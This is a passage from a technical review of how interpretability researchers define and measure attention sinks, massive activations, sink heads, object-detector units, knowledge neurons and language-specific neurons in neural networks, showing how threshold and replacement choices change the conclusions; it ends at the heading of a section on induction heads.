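where $a_{t,k}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $k$, with positions numbered from 0. The score of the first token falls in the middle layers and reaches its lowest point about where the secondary sinks appear. A first-token measure would show sinks weakening there, although some of the attention may simply have moved to other uninformative tokens. An average over the whole network would hide the change altogether, and a sink that lasts for two layers would hardly affect it.

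### Thresholds and text length

Kiya and colleagues provide a good test of the threshold because they repeated their main experiments at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They wanted to know why the first position attracts attention even without a special marker. One possible cause was rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most current models use to encode token order. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. To test this explanation, they gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position and measured the sink rate again.

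At the usual threshold of 0.3, the change was small in four of the five models. In Qwen2-7B, for example, the rate fell from 82% to 79%, but in Mistral-7B it rose from 3% to 15%. If the rotation caused the sink, the rate should have dropped sharply, but it didn't in any model at any of the four thresholds. The drop in Qwen2-7B did vary with the threshold, from less than 0.1 percentage points at 0.2 to about 8 points at 0.5, so someone who had used only the highest threshold might have concluded that the rotation played a modest role.

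The first token can attend only to itself, and Kiya and colleagues suspected that this helps make it a sink. In their second experiment, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, and it became a sink in all five models, although only weakly in Mistral-7B.

| Threshold | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Qwen2-7B, before | Qwen2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 75.3% |
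| 0.3 | 0.7% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The sink rate at position 16 rises at every threshold, so the conclusion about the cause holds at all of them. But the number of affected heads ranges from nearly all to almost none, depending on the threshold. This is partly because the first token remains a sink and takes attention that could otherwise go to position 16. No position can give more than half of its attention to each of two tokens, so it is hard for one head to pass a threshold of 0.5 for both.

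In short texts, a low threshold can count evenly spread attention as a sink. Kiya and colleagues gave models texts that repeated a single token. In Llama-2-7B, with 16 repetitions, the first-token sink rate was 96% at a threshold of 0.2 and practically zero at 0.3. The rate was high at 0.2 because the models were spreading their attention. A head that attends evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 from the first position, 1/2 from the second, 1/3 from the third and so on. These weights average 0.21 over 16 positions, just above the 0.2 threshold, and 0.07 over 64.

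Any claim about how attention sinks change with text length needs a stated baseline. In Rizwan and colleagues' small models, mean attention to the first token fell from 0.316 in texts of 96 tokens to 0.126 in texts of 768. They point out that it nevertheless rose relative to an even share of attention, from about 30 times to 97 times. They calculated the even share as 1 divided by the text length, which is right only for the last position, because earlier positions have fewer tokens to attend to. Averaging the even share over all the positions they measured gives ratios of about 7 and 16, so the sink still grows relative to an even share, but the ratios are much smaller.

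### The layer where a sink forms

To say when a sink forms, a researcher must reduce a layer-by-layer curve to one number. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) defines the onset for a given prompt as the first layer in which at least half of the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over all positions after the first 16. This definition adds two choices to the usual sink rate, namely the share of heads that must qualify and which positions to ignore.

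Yang and Song repeated the measurement with 24 combinations of these settings. The median onset was always layer 4 in Qwen2.5 and layer 7 in Qwen3, but it moved from layer 5 to 8 in GLM-4 and from layer 6 to 11 in GLM-Z1. They also labeled the models by how much onset varied between prompts, and these labels were less stable. Qwen3 counted as "deterministic" under 14 combinations and as "clustered" under 10, although its median never changed.

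The first crossing of a threshold can be brief, so Yang and Song also tried a stricter onset, which requires the condition to hold in two or three consecutive layers. To test whether hidden states indicate a coming sink before attention does, they compared prompts at the same layer of the same model. They predicted whether a sink would form soon, first from attention alone and then from attention plus hidden-state statistics. They scored the predictions by average precision, for which 1 is perfect.

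| Sink forms within | Gain, first crossing | Gain, two consecutive layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.107 | 0.217 |
| 3 layers | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| 4 layers | −0.021 | 0.045 (interval includes zero) |

The signal is clearest two to three layers before the sink under both definitions, and also under the version with three consecutive layers. The gain at two layers doubles under the stricter rule, so conclusions about the signal's timing are safer than conclusions about its strength.

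In some models, sinks have no single onset. In GLM-Z1, they appeared and disappeared several times in every prompt that Yang and Song checked for this. The problem is even clearer in Qwen3.6, where only 16 of the 64 layers have full attention. In texts of 256 tokens, 11 of 50 prompts met the sink condition at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. Of the 27 prompts that ever met it, only 5 still did at the next full-attention layer. The first-crossing rule still gives an onset for those 27 prompts, but that onset doesn't mark the start of a lasting sink.

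GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, needs a different correction. About half of its layers use sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token is outside the window, its weight is zero. Averaging over all layers would mix heads that could attend to the first token but give it little weight with heads that can't attend to it, so Yang and Song measured sinks in this model only in later full-attention layers.

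### Sinks without massive activations

Sinks and massive activations usually, but not always, occur together, so it can matter which of them a rule measures. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain why they usually coincide in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Early in the network, one or two blocks write very large values into a few coordinates of certain tokens' hidden states, almost always including the first token's. When the researchers put each vocabulary item in first position, more than 98% produced massive activations in each of the seven models tested. Later blocks add to the hidden state without overwriting it, so the large values persist until a block near the end cancels them.

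Before each attention block, most current models normalise the hidden state:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,000 and the rest equal to 1. After normalisation, the large one is about 64 and the others are about 0.03. Whatever else the token's hidden state contained has almost vanished. All tokens with massive activations therefore look nearly identical to the attention heads and produce nearly the same key. A head can learn queries that match this key, and the token becomes a sink.

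Sun and colleagues show that there are other ways to build a sink. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed one thing at a time.

| Training setup | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function applied to each coordinate in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
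| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 63.3% | 1,848 |

In the third row, activations shrink by a factor of about 40, while the sink rate barely changes. Without weight decay, activations triple and the sink rate falls. Small differences in sink rate probably mean little, because in the much smaller models of Rizwan and colleagues, mean attention to the first token ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 between training runs that differed only in random seed. But the changes in activation size are far too large to dismiss as seed variation. Under Mingjie Sun and colleagues' rule, a value above 100 could still count as massive, so only the third row certainly has no massive activations.

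Gating gives similar evidence. A gate lets the model scale down a head's output, so the head doesn't need to put attention on an irrelevant token. Rizwan and colleagues report results from Qiu et al. on a 15-billion-parameter model. A separate gate for each head cut mean attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate score, activations also shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of attention. The 46.7% is a share of attention, so it isn't comparable to the 46.0% in the table above, which is a share of heads.

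Massive activations can also occur without attention sinks within a single trained model. When Kiya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B texts made of one repeated token, every position had massive activations, but attention was spread out and the first-token sink rate was zero. A rule that identifies sinks by massive activations would count every token in such a text as a sink.

Yang and Song found that a sink can form before the extreme activation that is usually said to cause it. In Qwen3, the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, but the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of them and at layer 7 for the other 40. The activation can't have caused the sink in those 10 prompts. This result also depends on the threshold for "extreme". It holds for thresholds from 2,000 to 20,000 times the median, but lower ones pick up moderate outliers in earlier layers. The usual definition of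 a massive activation requires only 1,000 times the median, so the finding doesn't clearly apply to massive activations in that sense.

These results are compatible with a causal link between massive activations and sinks in ordinary models. Blayney and colleagues removed the massive activations from a Llama-based model by zeroing the output of one early feed-forward block, and its layer-to-layer changes in attention no longer resembled those of the original Llama. A model that has learned to form sinks using massive activations may well depend on them, while a model trained under other conditions can form sinks without them. Massive activations are thus a reasonable proxy for sinks in a standard model where someone has checked that the two coincide, but a poor one for comparing architectures, because changing the architecture can remove one and keep the other.

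### Whether sink heads are idle

Many researchers infer that a head with most of its attention on a sink is doing nothing, and some have proposed removing such heads to save computation. The argument rests on value vectors. A head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, which Yoo and colleagues split into two parts:

$$O_i = \sum_{j \in \text{sinks}} A_{i,j}\,v_j \;+ \sum_{j \notin \text{sinks}} A_{i,j}\,v_j .$$

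Sink tokens tend to have very short value vectors. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink with a value vector of length 0.05, that part of the output has length 0.04. The remaining 0.2 of attention, spread over value vectors of length 1, adds at most 0.2. The head's total output is therefore small and leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Kobayashi et al. (2020) had already found that heads in BERT put large weights on separator tokens with small value vectors.

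Yoo and colleagues tested the inference by removing heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time. They measured accuracy on AVHBench, which checks whether sound misleads a model about what is in a video, and the reverse. These are the six heads they list:

| Head | Sink score | Change in accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +1.36% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +1.14% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.70% |
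| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.76% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.68% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.91% |

The first and last heads have almost the same sink score, yet removing one helped and removing the other hurt. The head with the highest score also had a substantial effect. These results refute the claim that a high sink score makes a head dispensable. They don't show how many sink heads matter, because the six examples were chosen to illustrate both outcomes and aren't representative, and some of the smaller changes could be noise.

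A sink head could matter in at least two ways. The 0.2 of attention that goes elsewhere may carry something important, perhaps only on certain inputs. The sink's own value vector may also contribute. Most positions attend strongly to the sink, so they receive roughly the same vector from it, which acts as a constant added to the head's output. Yoo and colleagues think this constant is useful. They found that sink value vectors are short but have a distinct structure, and that rotating head outputs towards the sink's direction raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on three AVHBench tasks. These gains are too small to establish that the constant is useful.

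They also removed the sink pattern itself by setting a single coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which stopped most heads from attending to it. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos, fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in another model, SALMONN2+. This shows that these models rely on the sink, but the freed attention had to go to other tokens, which could itself have caused part of the drop.

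Wu and Summa ran a comparable test in Stable Diffusion 3 and got a different result. They blocked attention to the top sink of every head in the middle layer and generated images for 553 prompts. The match between image and prompt changed by 0.0005 on their main measure, well within the margin of 0.002 that they treated as equivalent. When they blocked the top five sinks, the images scored slightly lower on a model of human preferences but still matched the prompt about as well. Blocking sinks changed the images about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens. The sinks therefore affected the images but weren't necessary for following the prompt, so a researcher could call them important or unimportant depending on the outcome measured.

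The length of a head's output vector is a better score for finding idle heads than the head's attention to a sink, because it accounts for the value vectors. It would still wrongly label a head as idle if the head's small output matters a great deal to later layers, so removing the head remains the more direct test.

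## Neurons: when a unit counts as a detector or a store of knowledge

A neuron provides less evidence of its role than an attention head does, because it produces only one number for each input. Researchers infer the role from which inputs raise it or from what happens when they change that number. Names such as "butterfly detector", "knowledge neuron" and "French neuron" come from such inferences, and each kind of name has led to a dispute about measurement.

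### Object detectors in vision networks

The oldest of these disputes is about networks that classify photographs. Zhou et al. (2015) reported that such networks contain units that detect particular objects, such as lamps, and argued that these units help the network recognise the objects. Morcos et al. (2018) found that highly selective units weren't especially important to their networks' performance. The two teams had measured selectivity differently, so *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied a range of measures to the same units. The study mainly used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 categories, and recorded how about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers responded to 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly.

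| Measure | How to compute it | What counts as a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that come from one category | Above 0.75 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the mean activation for category $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ the mean for all other images | No fixed cut-off; the maximum is 1 |
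| Network Dissection | Area where the unit is active and the object is present, divided by the area where at least one of these holds | Above 0.04 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the category's images that activate the unit more than every image from outside the category | 1 for a perfect detector |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the threshold that makes this largest | 1 for a perfect detector |

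Recall is the share of the category's images that lie above a threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images that lie below it.

The measures gave very different results for AlexNet. In layer fc7, 14 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues analysed had a precision above 0.9, but 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9. The best recall at perfect precision in the whole network was only 0.08, for a unit that responds to monarch butterflies. This recall means that at least one photograph of something else activated the unit more strongly than 92% of the butterfly photographs did.

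A unit can easily get a high CCMAS because $\mu_{\neg A}$ averages over 999 other categories. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to 51 categories of the same size and not at all to the other 949. For any one of the 51, $\mu_{\neg A}$ is about 5% of $\mu_A$, so the CCMAS is 0.90. This would make the unit look highly selective, even though its response doesn't distinguish between the 51 categories.

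Even the object a unit appears to detect can depend on the measure. Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers synthetic images, each generated to activate one unit as strongly as possible. For one unit in layer conv5, the volunteers saw dogs in these images, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

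A butterfly unit in layer fc6 shows the limits of measuring precision on only the top-activating images. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 were monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98, so a very strong activation reliably indicated a butterfly. But the data contained 1,241 butterflies, of which 1,182 fell outside the top 60 and 72 didn't activate the unit at all. Even a perfect detector could fit only 60 butterflies in its top 60, so this precision doesn't show how the unit responds to the other 95% of the category.

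A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold that maximises informedness were false alarms. They count this as strong evidence against calling the unit a detector, but it is weaker than it sounds because butterflies make up only 0.17% of the photographs.

A hypothetical unit with a recall and a specificity of 0.95 each would respond to 1,179 of the 1,241 butterflies and to 5% of the 720,295 other photographs, or about 36,015. So 97% of the images above its threshold would be false alarms, although most people would call a medical test with the same recall and specificity good. To get as many hits as false alarms at this recall, the unit would need a specificity of 99.84%. The same arithmetic suggests a small error in the published figures. The best unit in the study had an informedness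 of 0.91, so its specificity was at least 0.91, and with this many butterflies its share of false alarms can't have exceeded about 98%.

Recall at perfect precision is also severe because the most activating photograph from outside the category sets the threshold. One mislabelled or unusual image among 720,295 can therefore ruin the score. Adding more photographs from outside the category can lower the score but never raise it. A precision-recall curve over all thresholds would be more informative than any of these single numbers, as long as it was reported with the share of butterflies in the data.

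Network Dissection has the most lenient cut-off, requiring only that the overlap between an object and a unit's active area exceed 0.04 of their combined area. If each covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is just above 0.04. Gale and colleagues checked the units with the highest overlap for "bus" in three newer networks. None reached a precision of 0.75, and one had a precision of zero. These figures may be slightly too low, since a photograph from another category may well contain a bus, but the bus units were also no more selective than the ones in AlexNet.

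Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a detector must be is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest a reasonable standard might require more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They also accept that the butterfly unit responds to something more common in butterflies than in other categories, a claim that holds under every measure they tried on the unit. Later ablations by Zhou and co-workers fit this claim, since removing the most selective units tended to harm performance on the corresponding categories more than on others. However, the claim that the network has object detectors depends on the measure used.

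### Knowledge neurons

Researchers of language models went further and proposed that a few neurons store a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each of its 36,864 feed-forward neurons by

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

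where $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt and $P(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value in brackets. This is the method of integrated gradients. It raises the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect of each small step on the answer.

For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$. The score is therefore how much the answer's probability drops when one sets that neuron alone to zero, apart from a small error because Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps.

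They then reduce the list in two stages. First, for each prompt, they keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score. Second, they keep only the neurons shared by more than a certain percentage of the prompts that express the same fact in different words. They start at 70% and adjust this threshold in steps of 5 points until the average number of neurons per fact is between 2 and 5.

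The procedure found 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. That number can't be evidence that facts are localised, because the researchers adjusted the threshold until they got it. Their baseline scores neurons by activation alone and uses the same adjustment. It found 3.96 neurons per fact, even though setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5%.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, counted the neurons that remain when the threshold is kept at its initial 70%. The average was about 0.2 for one kind of fact and about 10.5 for another. Adjusting the threshold removes this variation, which is the only part of the count that could indicate how localised a fact is.

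Dai and colleagues had better evidence than the count. Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations increased it by 31%. The method partly guarantees the first result, because it gives a neuron a high score when zeroing it lowers that probability. Two other results are more independent of the selection. Facts about different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.92 under the baseline. In new texts from the web, the neurons' activation averaged 0.485 when the text mentioned both parts of the fact and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first. So the selected neurons do respond to particular facts, but these results don't establish that they store them.

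Niu and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. The procedure traced the rule in BERT to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". When they set that neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely, but so did "scattered", which is common before plural nouns but doesn't require one. They concluded that the neurons hold patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

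They also found that zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the grammatical and the ungrammatical form. This is consistent with the 29% drop in probability for facts. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 and loses 29% of it, it still has 0.43 and may well remain the top answer. A neuron can therefore affect the probability a good deal while hardly affecting the output, and a paper's wording should reflect which of the two it measured.

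As an alternative to counting, Niu and colleagues proposed a measure with no threshold. They take the attribution scores of all neurons for each of $n$ prompts, scale each set to length 1, and compute

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the matrix made from these sets. The result is 1 if all prompts give the same pattern and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. Grammar and facts scored in the same range. This is a good measure of whether prompts agree, but not of how few neurons are involved, since a pattern spread evenly over all 36,864 neurons would also score 1 if every prompt produced it.

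The theory's weak point was agreement between the neurons found for different prompts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found the neurons for each wording of a fact separately, then calculated what share of them appeared for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if this share was below a threshold. They used both a fixed threshold and Otsu's method, which chooses the cut that best separates the scores into two groups. The table gives their results with the scoring method of Dai and colleagues. The last column is the average share over all facts, calculated from the averages they report for each group.

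| Model | Inconsistent facts, fixed threshold | Inconsistent facts, Otsu's threshold | Average share of repeated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 59% | 0.13 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60% | 79% | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.05 |

LLaMA3 has far more inconsistent facts than LLaMA2 with the fixed threshold, but slightly fewer with Otsu's. The average needs no threshold and is clearly lowest for LLaMA3, which settles the question. It also supports a stronger conclusion than the percentages do, because even in GPT-2 only about an eighth of the neurons appear for a second wording.

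Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other scoring methods, and the share of inconsistent facts changed by at most five points. But all three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they could share the same errors. The editing experiments are a useful check. Erasing the neurons for one wording in LLaMA3 rarely affected other wordings of an inconsistent fact (a score of 0.04, against 0.30 for consistent facts). Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity on unrelated text. Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them.

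The original procedure would have hidden this, because Dai and colleagues assumed that neurons specific to one wording were false positives and filtered them out. Chen and colleagues treat the same neurons as evidence against the theory. The average of 0.05 makes Chen and colleagues' reading more plausible, because the filter would discard nearly everything the scoring method found.

Later work raises doubts about the scores. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the attribution method on 20 prompts in one layer of a language model and found many of the same neurons whatever the fact, including eight that each appeared for at least 16 prompts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points, and the paper concludes that these neurons direct information rather than store it. By the formula above, though, zeroing a neuron with a high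 positive score should lower the probability. The 20 neurons may affect one another, or the implementation may differ from the formula. The finding also doesn't transfer directly to BERT, where unrelated facts shared almost no neurons after filtering.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods by how well they recover neurons that earlier experiments had shown to be causally important. Its own method learns importance scores by training. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the method matched or beat integrated gradients when Adam's small constant $\epsilon$ was 0.01, but did no better than chance when $\epsilon$ was 0.00000001. The constant therefore affects which neurons count as important, though few readers would think of it as part of the definition. Results also varied more between tasks when the researchers removed neurons by setting them to zero.

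*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) still uses the original method to find and strengthen neurons that supposedly store knowledge about social bias. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) instead argues that features are better units than neurons for analysing how models store facts.

### Language-specific neurons

A model that handles several languages has some neurons that respond mostly to one of them. The usual way to find them is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang et al. introduced in 2024. For each neuron, one computes the share of tokens in each language for which its activation is positive, then divides these shares by their sum so that they add up to 1. The score is the entropy of the result,

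$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} \tilde{r}_k \log \tilde{r}_k ,$$

where $\tilde{r}_k$ is the rescaled share for language $k$. Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity, and highest when all languages activate the neuron equally often. Here are four invented neurons in a model with seven languages:

| Neuron | Tokens with positive activation | LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| E | 40% in French, 1% in each other language | 0.62 |
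| F | 40% in Chinese and in Japanese, 1% in each other language | 0.97 |
| G | 90% in every language, with much higher values in French | 1.95 |
| H | 0.4% in French, 0.01% in each other language | 0.62 |

Neuron H is hardly ever active, yet it gets the same score as E. To exclude such cases, Tang et al. also required a neuron's activation share in at least one language to reach the 95th percentile of all shares. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons like F can still count as specific to two languages at once.

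Other researchers have changed parts of the rule. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the lowest 5% and lets one neuron belong to several languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also requires a dominant language and calls the neurons "language-associated", which suits its argument that models encode the writing system more than the structure of a language.

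Kojima et al. (2024) take the size of activations into account by treating each neuron as a classifier for a language and ranking neurons by average precision. They sort texts by how strongly each activates the neuron, compute the precision at each text in the target language (the share of texts down to that point that are in the language), and average the results. For French, the score is 1 if all the French texts come first, and about equal to the share of French texts in the sample if the order is random. Scores from samples with different mixes of languages therefore aren't comparable. Neuron G would rank high for French by this method, even though LAPE puts it among the least specific neurons.

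*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of activations. For each pair of languages $k$ and $k'$, it computes how much the neuron's two distributions overlap,

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\, dv ,$$

where $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. The method splits the languages into the two groups that are easiest to tell apart and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps the neuron only if no pair of languages from different groups overlaps by more than a threshold, which was 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap rule also separates neurons for a single language from neurons for several.

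LAPE identifies 4,587 language-specific neurons in both Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for many languages. That number is 1% of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama, so the match is not a finding about the two models. The overlap rule finds 2,972 single-language neurons in Llama and 3,800 in Aya. These counts can differ between models, but they still depend on a percentile the researchers chose.

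In Llama, the two rules select 989 of the same neurons. These make up 22% of LAPE's selection, 33% of the overlap rule's, and 15% of all neurons selected by either rule. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 30, so the rules clearly select for something in common, but most of the neurons on each list are missing from the other. In SmolLM3-3B the shared part is 14%. The separate category for several languages explains little of this mismatch, since it has only 654 neurons in Llama, while 3,598 of LAPE's neurons are missing from the overlap rule's single-language list.

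Counts for individual languages differ even more. Llama has 715 Chinese neurons by LAPE and 27 by the overlap rule, which classes another 376 as shared between Chinese and other languages, mostly Japanese. It has 61 English neurons by LAPE and 188 by the overlap rule. Llama therefore has more Chinese neurons than English ones under LAPE, but fewer under the overlap rule when only single-language neurons are counted.

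Researchers also disagree about which layers contain these neurons. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages and found that the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lie mainly in layers 17 to 28. They contrast this with earlier reports, on other models, of concentrations in both early and late layers. However, the paper behind the overlap rule describes such a U-shaped distribution in the same Llama model.

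The published counts fit both descriptions. The first five layers contain 4% of the neurons LAPE selects and 5% of those the overlap rule selects, less than the 16% that an even spread would give. This is still somewhat more per layer than in the layers just after them, so there is a faint U. The last eight layers contain 67% and 80%, respectively. Both rules therefore show a strong concentration late in the network, but whether there is an early peak depends on whether the first five layers are compared with an even spread or with the layers just after them.

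*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) defines "transfer neurons" by how they move the hidden state. Some move it from the region typical of one language towards a region that all languages share, and others move it back. They appear in similar layers to language-specific neurons, partly because Tezuka and Inoue looked for the first type only in layers 1 to 20 and the second only in layers 21 to 32. Neurons of the first type are barely language-specific, since language explains little of the variation in their activations (the correlation ratio is 0.03 to 0.05 for Dutch, Korean and Italian, and 0.16 for Japanese). Yet they are important for relating one language to another. The model places translations closer together than unrelated sentences, and turning off 1,000 of these neurons sharply reduced that difference.

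**Removing language neurons.** To test a language neuron, researchers replace its activation and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The natural replacement depends on how the neuron was identified. LAPE counts a neuron as active when its value is positive, so the natural replacement is zero. Under the overlap rule, a neuron is specific to English because its values in English differ from those in other languages, so it is natural to use its mean over the other languages. The table shows the increase in Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss on Wikipedia text in the neuron's own language.

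| Language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, mean | Overlap rule, zero | Overlap rule, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

A researcher who zeroed the overlap rule's English neurons would conclude that they do nothing. Their average activation is 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, so zeroing them barely changes their normal value for English. Setting them to 0.69 makes them behave as if the text were in another language. In a control, moving random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount raised the loss by 0.013, averaged over the seven languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage.

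This account fits English but works less well for Spanish. The Spanish neurons have an average activation of −0.01 on other languages, which is practically zero, yet replacing their activations with the mean does 11 times as much damage as replacing them with zero. The average may hide large differences between individual neurons. Until someone explains this, it seems best to report both replacements for every language.

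The neurons that both rules select had the most specific effect. Replacing them with the mean damaged the target language about 200 times as much as the others. The ratio was 75 for neurons that only the overlap rule selects and 5 for those that only LAPE selects. The exact ratios mean little when the damage to other languages is close to zero, but replacing the 989 shared neurons also damaged the target language more than twice as much as replacing the 3,598 that only LAPE selects.

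The selection rule also affects what "English neurons" appear to do. LAPE's 61 English neurons switched the output from another language into English 97% of the time, but from English into another language only 1% of the time. The overlap rule finds English neurons with negative average activations on English text, which LAPE tends to miss. These neurons switched the output into English 71% of the time and out of English 75% of the time.

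Researchers can also choose which number counts as a neuron's activation. In models with a gate, they can use the gate's value or the product of that value and a second signal, and the neuron passes on this product. The gate's value is positive about 25% of the time in Llama, and this share varies between languages. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so LAPE has almost no difference between languages to measure. When the researchers selected neurons by the product instead of the gate's value, the ratio of damage fell from 23 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 274 to 194 for the overlap rule.

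The replacement value affects the result even when the neurons stay the same. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, used LAPE neurons to try to push models from Indonesian towards other languages. In Qwen, this succeeded in about 90% of cases when they set the neurons to their median or maximum activation for the target language, in 41% when they set them to zero, and in 18% when they used a value from the low end of the activations in the test sentence. They counted any shift towards the target-language answer as a success, however small. Zeroing the English neurons in Gemma, which should switch English off, counted as a shift towards English every time.

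Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the neurons for the input language and turned on those for a target language, either by adding the target language's average activation to the existing one or by replacing the existing activation with it. With the top 5% of neurons, Llama answered in the target language 55% of the time with addition and 43% with replacement. With the top 1%, the rates were 42% and 36%. The success rate of steering with language neurons therefore depends on the cut-off and the intervention as well as the neurons.

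### Neurons that respond to several meanings

All these labels assume that researchers know what the inputs have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) shows how easily that assumption can fail. If a neuron responds to "bank" in texts about both loans and rivers, standard measures count two unrelated concepts, and researchers attribute the overlap to superposition when the neuron may just be responding to the word.

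To separate the two explanations, they compared pairs of sentences that share a word but not a meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not a word. In all nine models they tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were more similar when the sentences shared a word. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that had made a neuron appear to have several meanings contained the same word.

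This doesn't remove the evidence for superposition. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the usual score for the effect of word form in GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons labeled as having several meanings lost that label. They call this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that respond most reliably to each word.

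## Attention heads: induction, function vector and retrieval heads

Many of the best-studied attention heads fetch information from earlier in the prompt, but researchers identify them using different definitions of fetching. The longest dispute is about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a good model continues with "slow".

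### Induction heads and function vector heads

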